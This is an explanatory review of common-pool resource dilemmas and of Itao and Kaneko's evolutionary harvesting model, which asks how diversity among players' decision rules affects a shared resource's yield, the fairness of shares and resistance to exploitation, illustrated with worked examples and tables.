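# Strategic diversity within groups that share a resource: effects on efficiency, equity and resistance to invasion

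## Shared resources, evolving strategies and the kinds of diversity

A common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, forest, pasture or groundwater basin, is one that many people can use and that each use diminishes. The people who depend on one form a group, even if they did not choose to, because what one person takes is no longer available to the others. They may all follow the same rule for deciding when to harvest, or they may follow different rules, and it is an open question whether such differences help or hurt the group. Itao and Kaneko (2025), in *Anonymous monitoring enables turn-taking and sustainablity in collective resource governance*, simulated a harvesting game in which a moderate amount of difference helped the group get more from its resource, share the proceeds more evenly and resist exploitation by selfish newcomers. Testing that result requires distinguishing between the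 several things called "diversity".

### The tragedy of the commons

Users of a common-pool resource have a reason to take too much. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) gave the example of a herdsman who adds one more animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman gains nearly +1 because he keeps all the proceeds, but the damage from the extra grazing falls on every herdsman, so his share of it is only a fraction of −1. In their review, *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, Li, Liu and Tu (2026) trace the idea to lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in 1833 and note that Hardin argued by narrative and left the mathematics implicit.

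For example, three herders might share a pasture where each cow gives 12 litres of milk a day, less one litre for every cow on the pasture, because the cows compete for grass. Six cows give 6 litres each, or 36 in all, which is the most this pasture can yield (five cows or seven give 35). If each herder keeps two cows, each gets 12 litres. If one herder then adds a third cow, the seven cows give 5 litres each, so that herder gets 15 litres and the other two get 10 each. The new cow produces 5 litres and lowers the yield of the other six by 6 litres, but its owner loses only 2 of those 6 litres.

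A neighbour who also adds a third cow goes from 10 litres to 12, and the last herder then goes from 8 to 9 by doing the same. Each herder gains by adding a cow, but all three end up with 9 litres instead of the original 12. A herder who alone went back to two cows would get only 8 litres.

In the general form given by Li and colleagues, each user earns his effort multiplied by the average product of everyone's effort, minus his own costs. The average product falls as total effort rises, but in a group of N each user bears only 1/N of the damage he does. The waste therefore tends to grow with the group. Eleven herders on the same pasture would end up with one cow each and 11 litres between them, out of a possible 36.

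This prediction applies to users without effective rules, and real communities often avoid the predicted outcome. Li and colleagues credit the political economist Elinor Ostrom with showing how often communities organise themselves to avoid it. Itao and Kaneko collect examples from the field literature of communities that limit when people use a resource, by fishing only in even-numbered years, farming only on set weekdays, or taking turns with irrigation water.

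### Common-pool resources and public goods

A public good is a benefit that contributors provide and every member of the group enjoys, including those who contribute nothing. Fire protection and weather forecasts are standard examples. It is hard to exclude people from either a public good or a common-pool resource, but the two differ in what economists call subtractability, which is whether one person's use leaves less for others. A fish that one boat lands is no longer available to other boats, whereas a forecast stays just as useful however many people read it. People are therefore tempted to take too much from a common-pool resource and to contribute too little to a public good.

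The distinction matters for diversity because users can benefit from staying out of each other's way only where one user's use leaves less for the others. Two boats fishing the same shoal on the same morning interfere with each other, and both may do better if their habits differ enough to bring them there on different days. Two readers of the same forecast gain nothing by reading it at different hours. This is a reason to be careful about applying results from public goods to fisheries, or the reverse.

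A good's category can change over time. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, stress that excludability and subtractability depend on the technology and institutions of the day. For example, a new device for keeping out people who do not pay can make a public good more like a private one. A commons can also contain a public good. When one fisher patrols the bay against outsiders, the whole village benefits, including those who do not help.

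### How strategies evolve

Unlike the herders above, players in an evolutionary model do not calculate. Each player carries a strategy, a rule that turns what the player observes into an action. A few numbers, called the player's decision parameters, determine how the rule responds. Players meet in groups, act and collect payoffs, and a player's overall payoff is its fitness. Strategies with high fitness leave more copies than others, and the copying is slightly inexact. The copies can represent children or imitators.

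This is a game because an individual's fitness depends on who else is in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* recounts an example from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Neither sex is inherently better, but members of the rarer sex have higher fitness, so the population settles at equal numbers of males and females.

Itao and Kaneko divide the population into groups of equal size, give each group its own resource, and let it play for 1,000 steps. A player's fitness is its average wealth over those steps. Its number of offspring is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the player's fitness divided by the average fitness of the whole population. On the pasture, a herder with 15 litres in a population that averages 12 would have 1.25 offspring on average, and one with 10 litres would have 0.83. Offspring inherit their parent's decision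 parameters with a small random error in each. The next generation then starts in randomly formed groups with fresh resources.

If a herder's rule is only a fixed number of cows, this cycle favours greed. Keeping three cows always yields more milk than keeping two: 15 litres against 12 when both partners show restraint and keep two, 12 against 10 when one does, and 9 against 8 when neither does. Groups in which everyone keeps two cows do best, but the groups re-form at random every generation, so restrained herders cannot stay together. The population's yield falls to 9 litres per herder.

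Rules that respond to other people's behaviour can stop overuse from spreading. Suppose every herder keeps two cows as long as the others do, and three as soon as anybody else keeps more than two. A mutant with three cows gets 15 litres on the first day and 9 on every later day, while herders in groups without a mutant get 12 every day, so from the third day on the mutant has less milk in total. The two herders who respond also lose milk, dropping from 10 litres to 9. But most herders who follow the rule are in groups without a mutant and lose nothing, whereas a mutant faces the response in every group. This kind of punishment by overuse also evolved in Itao and Kaneko's simulations, although it was not built into the rules of the game.

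### Efficiency, equity and evolutionary robustness

Three outcomes can tell us whether a group is doing well.

Efficiency is the group's total fitness relative to the most the resource could yield. A living stock yields that maximum only if it has time to regrow. Li and colleagues explain that, under the standard logistic growth curve, a stock grows fastest at half its habitat's carrying capacity. Harvesting too rarely can therefore lower the yield, as can harvesting too often. In Itao and Kaneko's game, the maximum total fitness is 1 for every group size.

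Equity is how evenly payoffs are distributed among the members of a group, and it depends on the period over which payoffs are counted. If two fishers go out on alternate days, their payoffs are completely unequal on any single day but equal over two weeks. Fitness is averaged over the whole game, so players who take turns in this way count as equal.

Resident strategies, the ones already common in a population, are evolutionarily robust if a rare new strategy, called a mutant, would do no better than they do. A robust strategy can still be a bad one. For example, when three herders keep three cows each, their strategies are robust, but they waste a quarter of what the pasture could give.

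On the same pasture, a group can do much better on one of the three outcomes than on another. Each row of the table describes a group whose members keep fixed numbers of cows.

| Cows kept | Litres for each herder | Group total (most possible: 36) | What a lone departure brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 24, 6, 6 | 36 | A herder with one cow who goes to three has 12 litres instead of 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 27 | A herder who goes to five cows has 25 litres instead of 9 |
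| 4, 3, 2 | 12, 9, 6 | 27 | No herder gains by any change |

The 4-1-1 group is efficient but neither equal nor robust. Members of the 1-1-1 group have equal shares, but they keep so few cows that grass goes uneaten, and the first herder to keep more gains a lot. The 4-3-2 group is robust, though it is neither efficient nor equal. Its poorest member gets 6 litres and would gain nothing by adding a third cow, because ten cows give only 2 litres each. The group also resists a mutant that replaces a member picked at random, since the mutant can expect at most 9 litres, which is the group's own average. A group can be efficient, equal and robust at once if its herders keep two cows each and all go to three when somebody cheats. They then have 36 litres in equal shares and can resist mutants over any length of time.

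Evolved strategies show the same split between efficiency and robustness. Itao and Kaneko (2025), in *Self-organized institutions in evolutionary dynamical-systems game*, studied an earlier, two-player version of the game. In the most efficient pattern, the players alternated, each harvesting once in six steps, for a fitness of 0.53. These players did not harvest faster when a partner harvested every three steps, so such a partner could exploit them. One of the rules that produced four-step turns had a fitness of only 0.47, but its players harvested faster against a greedy partner, and no rule in the range tested could invade. However, against 100 partners whose parameters were scattered around its own, the four-step rule averaged 0.31, because it often set off punishment, while the six-step rule averaged 0.51.

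Their formal definition of robustness is looser than the classic one, the evolutionarily stable strategy that the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1972. A mutant that behaves exactly like the residents is enough to deny a strategy that title, and in the harvesting game such mutants always exist. So they ask for less. Write h(r, m) for the fitness of a resident rule r in a game with a mutant rule m, h(m, r) for the mutant's fitness in that game, and h(r, r) and h(m, m) for games between two of a kind. The resident rule is robust within a radius ε if, for every mutant whose parameters lie no further than ε away, one of these conditions holds:

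- h(r, r) ≥ h(m, r). Against a resident, the mutant earns no more than another resident would.
- h(r, m) ≥ h(m, r) > h(r, r) ≥ h(m, m). The mutant gains by entering, but the resident it meets gains at least as much, and mutants among themselves do no better than residents among themselves. The residents then remain the majority.

Itao and Kaneko use a simpler measure for groups of five, where the residents may differ from one another. They fix four residents, vary the fifth player's rule, and compare that player's fitness with the average fitness in a group of residents only. A player with higher fitness than that average is a possible invader.

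### What counts as strategic diversity

In the multi-player game a player observes the resource stock, its own wealth and the average wealth of the group. It harvests when

stock + S × own wealth + A × average wealth > 0

and waits otherwise. Everyone uses this formula. Players differ only in S and A, their two decision parameters. Strategic diversity is the spread of such parameters among the members of one group. To control it, Itao and Kaneko choose a central pair of values and multiply each player's S and A by independent random numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. At σ = 0 all the rules are identical. At σ = 0.1, around a centre of S = −20 and A = 17, the players' weights scatter with standard deviations of 2 and 1.7.

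Diversity in this sense is a property of a group, not of a single player. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) likewise describe heterogeneity in teams of learning robots as a relation among agents. Diversity is also independent of the group's average strategy. If every fisher in a village becomes more cautious by the same amount, the average changes but the spread stays the same.

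Several other differences are also called diversity. Wealth is an input to a player's rule, so two fishers with the same S and A but very different savings are strategically uniform. Position means whom a player affects and who affects that player. In the irrigation game that Li and colleagues describe, the upstream farmer can steal water and the downstream farmer can watch for theft. They face different choices because of where their fields lie, even if their characters are the same.

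Differences in ability or information are also distinct from differences in strategy. A bigger net changes how much a fisher catches, and an echo sounder changes what the fisher knows before deciding. But such differences can lead to differences in strategy. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes experiments in which simulated agents with fixed physical differences learned by trial and error. When each agent could learn its own policy, the distance between two agents' learned behaviour was proportional to the physical difference between them. An experimenter who varies ability may therefore also be varying strategy, and would have to measure both to know which one caused the result.

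The number of actions available to each player is also distinct from σ. Players in the harvesting game have two actions, harvest and wait. Adding a third, such as reporting an offender, would give every player more options without changing σ.

Variety between groups is perhaps the easiest to confuse with strategic diversity, because it also consists of differences in decision parameters. Suppose every fisher in one village has S = −10 and every fisher in another has S = −30. The standard deviation is 10 across the whole population and zero within each village. If the fishers are then redistributed at random, the population is as varied as before, but most of the variety will be within villages, the only place it can affect how neighbours get along.

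*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) offers a test for telling differences in situation from differences in strategy. Two agents are of the same structural type if, when they are exchanged along with their actions and observations, every possible set of policies still earns the correspondingly exchanged values. Neither the agents' actual behavior nor the starting state affects this classification. By that reasoning, all players in the harvesting game are of one type, since they have the same net, the same view of the group and the same two actions. The remaining differences, which σ measures, correspond to the category that Wang and Lawry's survey of older taxonomies lists as policy heterogeneity.

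### Two hard cases

Players with the same rule can behave differently, which complicates the definition. For example, suppose the stock is 0.5 and three players own 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so that the average is 1. If all three have the rule S = −20, A = 17, then under the formula a player harvests if its own wealth is below 17.5 / 20, or 0.875. The poorest player therefore harvests and the other two wait.

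In the simulations, this small asymmetry grows into a lasting division of labour. Players start with a wealth of 1 plus random noise with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32). Those who harvest at the same moments receive equal payoffs and their differences fade, while differences grow between players who harvest at different moments. A group of five players with identical rules can therefore split into two clusters (sets of players who harvest together), and luck largely determines who ends up in which.

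By this definition, a group of identical players has no strategic diversity, however varied its behaviour looks. This is the right result for judging whether diversity helps. If identical players already take turns, turn-taking alone is not evidence that different rules help. Only an improvement beyond what identical players achieve can count in favour of diversity. Similarly, Bettini and colleagues report that a team of learning agents sharing one policy can sometimes imitate a varied team by using cues in its input, though the imitation is often brittle under real-world noise.

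In the opposite case, players follow different rules but take the same actions. This happens if only the poorest player's S is changed, to −21. That player's cut-off falls to 0.833, which is still above the 0.8 the player owns, so the player harvests. At S = −22, the cut-off falls to 0.795 and the player waits.

Itao and Kaneko found regions of this kind in the two-player game. Within such a region, the parameters can drift without changing the players' fitness or their mode, which is the repeating pattern of harvests and resource levels. The pattern changes abruptly at the edge of the region. They also proved that if two rules belong to the same region when each plays against itself, they produce the same pattern when they play each other.

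Bettini and colleagues give a reason not to count a difference as diversity when it changes nothing. They argue that agents with different parameters can still behave the same way, so they measure diversity from outputs. They compare how two agents would act on the same observation, over a sample of observations from actual runs, and average across pairs. Both hard cases can score zero on this measure.

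The two-player results give a good reason to count differences between rules even when they don't show in behaviour. Two of the six-step rules that Itao and Kaneko examined come from the same region. When they play each other, they are indistinguishable and each earns 0.53. Yet one is robust against mutants within a radius of 0.5 and the other only within 0.1, because they respond differently to partners unlike themselves. A difference between rules can therefore have no effect while the group is undisturbed but matter when a selfish mutant arrives, and a measure based only on undisturbed behaviour would miss it.

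Defining diversity by parameters has two drawbacks. Increasing σ may have no effect at first and then a large one, so comparing only two values of σ can mislead. Researchers also cannot observe a fisher's parameters directly. They have to put members of a group in the same situation and see whether their choices differ, which reveals only the differences that the situation brings out.

A simulation can test this more directly by fixing the central values of S and A, the resource and the distribution of starting wealth, then raising σ from zero and recording the group's total fitness, the evenness of its members' fitness and the gain available to a mutant. Each value of σ requires many groups. With five players and σ = 0.1, the average weight in a particular group typically misses the intended centre by 4 or 5 per cent, so a single group may do well because of a better average rather than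 its spread. Over many groups these errors cancel, and the simulation can then show how more spread affects efficiency, equity and evolutionary robustness when the average rule is held fixed.

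## A model of harvesting with evolving decision rules

In Itao and Kaneko's multi-player model, players follow rules to decide whether to harvest a regrowing resource or wait, and inheritance alters those rules from one generation to the next. The approach goes back to work that Eizo Akiyama and Kaneko published from 2000 onwards. *Dynamical Systems Game*, a summary of that work, describes games that change because of what the players do. Harvesting is such a game, because every catch shrinks the stock, and the same action can earn a lot at one moment and little at the next.

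### One step of the game

M players share one resource. Its stock, x, lies between 0 (nothing left) and 1 (as much as the habitat can hold), and each player has some wealth, y. A step runs as follows:

1. Each player harvests if x + S·y + A·(group average of y) is above zero, and otherwise waits.
2. The stock grows to r(x) = 2x − x².
3. Each harvester takes a fraction 0.9/M of the grown stock. If k players harvest, r(x)·(1 − 0.9k/M) remains for the next step.
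4. Each player loses a quarter of its wealth to consumption or decay and adds its catch, if it has one.

With five players, each harvester takes 18 per cent of the regrown stock. If the stock is 0.5, it grows to 0.75, and two harvesters take 0.135 each and leave 0.48. A player who starts the step with a wealth of 0.10 ends it with 0.21 if they harvest or 0.075 if they wait.

If all five harvest at once, they leave a tenth of the stock. A small stock roughly doubles in each step and never grows faster than that, so three steps multiply it by less than eight. A group that always harvests together must therefore wait at least four steps between harvests, or the stock dwindles to nothing.

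Wealth decays, so it mostly reflects recent catches, and more than half of a catch is gone after three steps. Each unit caught adds 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 to the running total of the player's wealth, so over a long game a player's fitness is about four times its average catch per step. The stock grows by at most 0.25 per step, at x = 0.5, so a group's total fitness cannot exceed 1.

Players choose when to harvest but not how much to take, and the results depend on this restriction. In one variant of their two-player game, Itao and Kaneko let the fraction taken evolve along with the other parameters. They report that players then tend to take a little at every step, which makes periodic harvesting unlikely to evolve unless each harvest also has a cost, which they set at 0.01. The model therefore fits resources that people harvest on separate occasions, such as fishing voyages or turns at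 a sluice gate, better than those they can draw on continuously.

Each generation begins with a stock of 0.1 and wealth of about 1 per player. After 1,000 steps, the players reproduce and their offspring form new groups.

### What S and A mean

S is the weight a player gives to its own wealth. If S is negative, the player becomes less willing to harvest as it gets richer. A is the weight it gives to the average wealth of the group, and if A is positive, the player becomes more willing to harvest as that average rises. The stock always has a weight of 1, so the sizes of S and A determine how much wealth counts compared with the stock.

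For a player with S = −20 and A = 17, the rule amounts to harvesting when

own wealth < 0.85 × average wealth + stock/20.

Suppose the average is 0.12, a typical value in a group of five with a total fitness of 0.6. At a stock of 0.36 the cut-off is also 0.12, so poorer-than-average players harvest and richer ones wait. At a stock of 0.6 the cut-off is 0.132, so players slightly richer than average harvest too, and at a stock of 0.1 it is 0.107. Raising the stock from 0.1, nearly empty, to 0.6, fairly full, therefore moves the cut-off by only 0.025, as much as a rise of 0.03 in average wealth does. With weights this large, a player's wealth relative to the others matters more than the stock does.

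Because the average includes the player's own wealth, a fifth of A applies to that wealth in a group of five. The total weight on the player's own wealth is therefore −20 + 3.4, or −16.6, and the weight on the wealth of each of the other four players is 3.4.

### How the rule evolved

Itao and Kaneko ran the model with 100 groups of five for 3,000 generations. Mutation added a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter. All players started with S = 0 and A = 0, so they harvested whenever there was any stock. In such a group, the stock drops from 0.1 to 0.019 in the first step and keeps falling. The players have little fitness, and almost all of it comes from their starting wealth.

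By generation 100, players still harvested often, but at different rates, and those who harvested most benefited from the others' restraint. By generation 300, most had slowed down enough for the resource to recover, though some exploitation remained. By generation 3,000, each player in Itao and Kaneko's example group harvested once every three steps. The players took turns in three clusters, one with a single player and two with a pair each.

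Over this period S fell and A rose. In successful populations, S/A generally stayed between −1.3 and −1.1, so a player's own wealth reduced its tendency to harvest slightly more than the group's wealth increased it. Itao and Kaneko summarize the evolved rule as "wait when rich, harvest when below average".

Players who wait when rich give the stock time to regrow, but if they did nothing else, a greedy neighbour could take the fish they left. A positive A makes this harder, because the neighbour's wealth raises the average and makes the others harvest sooner. Selection favours this combination because fitness is measured relative to the whole population. The richest player in a ruined group, though greedy, can leave fewer offspring than an ordinary member of a group that is doing well.

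This account is based on one illustrated run, but Itao and Kaneko also varied the growth rate, the harvested fraction, the decay of wealth and the mutation rate, with 100 trials per setting. Sustainable use emerged throughout the ranges they tried, and groups of three and of ten evolved similarly. However, the players always observe the stock and the average without error, and the resource grows without random shocks. Itao and Kaneko leave open what happens when either assumption fails.

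### Why identical players form clusters

To understand why players with the same rule can split into clusters, it helps to rewrite the sum that decides whether a player harvests:

[x + (S + A) × average wealth] + S × (own wealth − average wealth)

The part in square brackets is the same for every player who shares the rule, so their decisions differ only because of the last term, which S magnifies. For example, if the stock is 0.4, the average wealth is 0.12 and S + A = −3, the bracket is 0.04. If S = −4 and A = 1, a player waits only if it is richer than the average by 0.01 or more. If S = −20 and A = 17, a lead of 0.002 is enough. Players with small weights tend to harvest together because they respond mostly to the stock, which is the same for all of them. When the weights are large and have opposite signs, the poorer players harvest while the richer ones wait.

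Harvesting makes the poorer members richer than the others, so they then wait while the others take their turn. Within a cluster, catches are equal, so the decay of wealth removes a quarter of any remaining difference in wealth at each step.

We can use the equations to follow this from the start for five players with S = −20 and A = 18. Players 1 to 5 have starting wealths of 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, respectively. A player harvests if its wealth is below the cut-off in the table, which is a twentieth of the stock plus 0.9 times the average wealth.

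| Step | Stock | Cut-off | Players who harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.905 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.693 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.538 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.424 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.342 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.276 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.417 | 0.233 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.238 | 1, 2 |
| 9 | 0.330 | 0.217 | 3, 4 |
| 10 | 0.352 | 0.204 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 11 | 0.267 | 0.209 | 3, 4 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.192 | 1, 2, 5 |

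At first only the two poorest players harvest. Their catches are small compared with everyone's starting wealth, so the order takes several steps to change. From step 9 onwards the pattern is fixed. Players 3 and 4 harvest in one step and the other three in the next, and the stock eventually alternates between about 0.17 and 0.14. The larger cluster contains the two players who started poorest and the one who started richest. By step 12, the gap between players 1 and 5 has shrunk from 0.6 to less than 0.02.

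Chance plays a large part in this. In step 7, player 2 waits because its wealth is 0.0004 above the cut-off. If it had started with slightly less wealth, it would have harvested, and the clusters might have been different. Itao and Kaneko found that groups with exactly the same parameters form at most two clusters.

Large weights make lockstep fragile but do not rule it out. A difference in wealth too small to change anyone's action shrinks by a quarter each step, so a group that gets close enough to lockstep can stay in it. For example, five players with S = −20 and A = 17 whose wealths are almost equal when the stock is high can keep harvesting together every fourth step. The random differences at the start of each generation make a group less likely to reach this state.

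### Punishment by harvesting

Players in the model cannot fine a cheat or exclude one from the resource. They can respond only by harvesting more, which leaves less for the cheat and everyone else.

The response occurs because A is positive. Suppose one of five players harvests greedily and builds up 0.20 of extra wealth. The group average rises by 0.04, which raises the cut-off by 0.034 for a player with S = −20 and A = 17. A fall in the stock from 0.5 to 0.3 over the same period lowers the cut-off by only 0.01. The others therefore harvest more readily even though the resource has become scarcer.

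In one simulation, Itao and Kaneko took a group from generation 3,000 and made one player harvest once out of turn, without changing its rule. For the next three steps the others harvested more often and that player harvested less, and then everyone waited for the stock to recover. The group returned to its original cycle within 15 steps. The decay of wealth helps to explain why the disturbance passes, since only about 1 per cent of any catch is left in a player's wealth after 15 steps.

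In the other simulation, they turned the same player into a persistent cheat by adding 6 to the sum that decides whether it harvests. With S = −20, this would raise the player's cut-off by 0.3, more than twice the average wealth in a typical group, so the player would harvest at almost every opportunity. The others responded by harvesting more, and harvested more still as the cheat continued. After 30 steps, the group had not settled into a regular cycle, but it was moving towards one with a lower average stock. Fitness fell for both the cheat and the players who responded.

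The strength of the response depends on how long the offence lasts. Itao and Kaneko compare this with the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in many lasting commons, where a first offence brings a mild penalty and repeated offences bring heavier ones. *Cooperation in the commons with unobservable actions* reaches a related result for users who calculate their best course but cannot observe what others take. It proposes harsh punishment after a defection, followed by forgiveness, and shows when this strategy can sustain cooperation. Players in the harvesting model instead follow the same rule throughout, without working out a punishment or deciding to forgive, and the extra harvesting stops when the differences in wealth that caused it have faded.

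The comparison with Ostrom is limited, however, because extra harvesting harms every player, including those who have done nothing wrong, whereas a village council's fine falls on the offender. Extra harvesting also weakens the group when the stock is already under pressure.

### From two players to many

Itao and Kaneko published the two-player version of the model in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. Each player in it observes the stock, its own wealth and its partner's wealth, and harvests if

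x + S × own wealth + O × partner's wealth > 0.

Harvests are larger than in the later model. A lone harvester takes two thirds of the stock. If both harvest, each takes four ninths and one ninth remains. Wealth decays by a fifth per step.

In a run with 300 players, restraint, punishment and turn-taking evolved one after another. The players began by overharvesting. Then S and O both fell, so that players waited when either they or their partner was rich. This let the stock recover, but players also held back when a greedy partner was rich. Next, S fell well below O, and players began to harvest when only their partner was rich. Exploiting a partner no longer gave an advantage, and by generation 300 both players harvested equally often and at the same times. S then fell further, and by generation 1,500 the players were taking turns.

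Itao and Kaneko also removed one piece of information at a time. Coordination still evolved when players could not observe the stock, but overharvesting took over when either their own wealth or their partner's was hidden. Seeing the partner's actions worked as well as seeing the partner's wealth. Knowing how both players were faring therefore did more to keep a pair from ruining its resource than knowing the state of the resource.

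The two-player equations also show why a rule must meet more conditions to produce turn-taking than to produce simultaneous harvesting. If both players harvest together every fourth step, their wealths are always equal, so only the sum S + O matters, and any sum between −1.85 and −0.88 works. To alternate, a player must also wait when it is richer and harvest when it is poorer, which requires a suitable balance between S and O. Two players with S = −3 and O = 1.4 meet both sets of conditions and can settle into either pattern, depending on where they start.

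In the model's equations, players can only harvest or wait. Whether a harvest counts as fair use, cheating or punishment depends on the circumstances and on how the partner reacts to it. RIKEN's summary for general readers, *Modeling the formation of self-organized institutions* (2025), instead describes the players as having three options, which are to cooperate, to punish and to be selfish.

With two players, each can calculate the other's wealth by doubling the average and subtracting their own. With three or more, a player can calculate only the total wealth of the others. If one of five players has 0.10 and the average is 0.14, the other four have 0.60 between them. They may have 0.15 each, or one may have 0.42 and the other three 0.06 each. The player's rule gives the same result in both cases, although only the second suggests that somebody is taking too much.

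With five players, clusters can also differ in size. Two players who alternate are in the same position, half a cycle apart, but five can't divide into two equal clusters, and the smaller cluster usually does worse.

### How σ changes a group

In the evolutionary runs, mutation creates differences between players, and selection acts on those differences. To study the effect of diversity by itself, Itao and Kaneko ran the model without evolution. They drew five players' values of S and A around a central pair, let the players play, and repeated this 100 times for each central pair.

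Because σ scatters S and A independently, it changes the ratio S/A as well as the size of the weights. If a single random factor multiplied both of a player's weights, S/A would stay the same and only the influence of the stock would vary. With separate factors, the standard deviation of S/A is about √2 σ times the size of the ratio. Around S = −20 and A = 17, where the ratio is −1.18, a σ of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.17.

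This spread is large compared with the band from −1.3 to −1.1, in which groups of identical players do best. The band is 0.2 wide, while one standard deviation on either side of the centre covers 0.33. About 44 per cent of players drawn in this way fall inside the band, about 32 per cent fall on the greedy side of it and about 24 per cent on the cautious side. Fewer than two groups in a hundred have all five members inside the band.

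However, the members' deviations from the centre partly cancel out, and in about 80 per cent of such groups the average S divided by the average A still lies in the band. A typical group at σ = 0.1 therefore has a sound average rule, but several of its members have rules that would work badly if everyone in the group used them.

Small differences can also change which players harvest together. In the settled cycle of the five players with S = −20 and A = 18, the three members of the larger cluster each have a wealth of 0.096 when their turn comes, the average is 0.102 and the stock is 0.17. With S = −20, all three harvest. If one of them has S = −21 instead, the sum is just below zero and that player waits. One step later it is the poorest of the five and harvests with the two players in the smaller cluster, which makes theirs the larger cluster for that step.

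## Efficiency: does diversity raise the yield of the resource?

Itao and Kaneko found that moderate diversity raised the average yield in their simulations of groups of three or more players. They attribute the gain to timing, because players with different rules spread their harvests in a way that helps the stock regrow. The model's equations support much of this explanation, but they also imply that players with identical rules can time their harvests just as well if the shared rule is suitable.

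### The largest possible yield

A group gets the most from the resource by harvesting the same amount at every step. Suppose its members together take a fraction h of the regrown stock each time. The stock x then settles at the level where growth replaces the catch:

x = (1 − h)(2x − x²), so x = (1 − 2h)/(1 − h)

and the group's catch per step is

h(1 − 2h)/(1 − h)²

The steady catch per step is largest when h is one third. A stock of 0.5 grows to 0.75, the group takes 0.25, and 0.5 remains for the next step. Total wealth settles at four times the catch per step, so total fitness is 1.

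If all five members of a group harvested at every step, they would take 90 per cent of the stock each time. To take a third on average, each must harvest in 37 per cent of steps (0.333/0.9), so an average of 1.85 members harvest per step.

Uneven harvesting reduces the stock's growth. A stock held at 0.5 grows by 0.25 in each step, but one that averages 0.5 by spending half its time at 0.3 and half at 0.7 grows by only 0.21. Harvesting too often is worse than harvesting too rarely. The stock dies out at a harvesting frequency of 56 per cent, but steady harvesting at 19 per cent, which is as far below the best frequency as 56 per cent is above it, still gives a total fitness of 0.64.

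A rule from fishery science gives the same optimum. Cattoni, South and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, describe a classic result by Reed, who showed that fishers maximise their long-run catch by always leaving the same stock behind and taking only the surplus. If a fish caught later is worth as much as one caught now, the best stock to leave is the one at which an extra fish left in the water adds exactly one fish to the next stock. In the harvesting model that point is x = 0.5. Under Reed's rule, fishers also wait whenever the stock is below the target. The rule does not require fishers to differ from one another, because the yield does not depend on who catches the surplus.

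The target depends on how the species grows. Cattoni and colleagues compare the usual growth curves with a "hockey-stick" curve, on which a population multiplies at a constant rate until it fills its habitat. For a species that grows by 25 per cent per step, this curve implies leaving 80 per cent of the habitat's capacity, compared with 47 per cent under a common alternative. When they fitted three curves to data from 284 fisheries, the data rarely gave overwhelming support to any one of them. The figure of 37 per cent is therefore specific to the model's growth curve and harvest size, and a real fishery could have a very different optimum.

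### The reported gain

Itao and Kaneko illustrate the effect of diversity with four cycles in groups of five. In the shortest, a cluster of three players and a cluster of two take turns. The longer cycles become more common as the players' rules become more varied. The last column of the table gives the total fitness, calculated from the formula above, of a group that harvests steadily at the same average frequency.

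| Length of cycle | Harvesting frequency | Reported total fitness | Steady harvesting at that frequency (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| 7 steps | 0.486 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| 22 steps | 0.482 | 0.680 | 0.718 |
| 50 steps | 0.492 | 0.609 | 0.653 |

The best of the longer cycles, which has seven steps, yields a quarter more than the two-step cycle, although its players harvest only slightly less often. In all four cycles, either two or three players harvest at each step. In the two-step cycle, three harvest at one step and two at the other, which averages 17.5 harvests over seven steps. In the seven-step cycle, three harvest at three steps and two at the other four, which makes 17 harvests.

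Such a small change matters because these groups are close to exhausting their resource. With steady harvesting, a frequency of 0.500 keeps the stock at 0.18, and a frequency of 0.482 lets it recover to 0.23. A larger stock produces more growth, so the group catches more even though it harvests less.

The calculated column rises almost as much as the reported one. Between the 2-step and 22-step cycles, for example, reported fitness increases by 0.137 and calculated fitness by 0.123. The lower frequency can therefore account for nearly nine tenths of the improvement, which leaves little for a smoother pattern of harvests to explain. Diversity could still be the underlying cause if it lowers the frequency.

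### From different rules to a higher yield

Itao and Kaneko's explanation has several steps, and some are better supported than others.

Different decision rules can raise a group's efficiency by splitting up players who would otherwise harvest together. Something similar happens in beehives. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) compares colonies whose workers have several fathers with colonies whose workers have only one. Nest temperatures tend to be more stable in the mixed colonies, partly because their workers start ventilating the hive at different temperatures, which keeps the whole colony from overreacting. Crowding onto the same choice is also a problem in minority games, where players gain by choosing what most others do not.

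Differences can also create synchrony, as *Random heterogeneity outperforms design in network synchronization* (2021) reports for networks of oscillators, which are units that repeat a cycle and influence one another's timing. Across 100 random sets of differences between the oscillators, intermediate amounts of variation consistently brought them into step. Whether variation separates or aligns the members of a group depends on how they interact. In the harvesting model, it tends to separate them because each player compares its wealth with a cut-off, and small differences between rules can put players on opposite sides of it.

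Less rigid clusters allow more patterns. Groups whose players have identical rules form at most two clusters, whereas diverse groups can form three or more, and some players can move between clusters. In the seven-step cycle, two pairs take turns while the fifth player sometimes joins one pair and sometimes the other.

Longer cycles also let a group adjust its harvesting frequency more finely. Players who alternate in two clusters without a break harvest exactly half the time. Over seven steps, five players have 35 opportunities to harvest, so their average frequency can change by as little as 3 percentage points. Over 50 steps, it can change by as little as 0.4 points.

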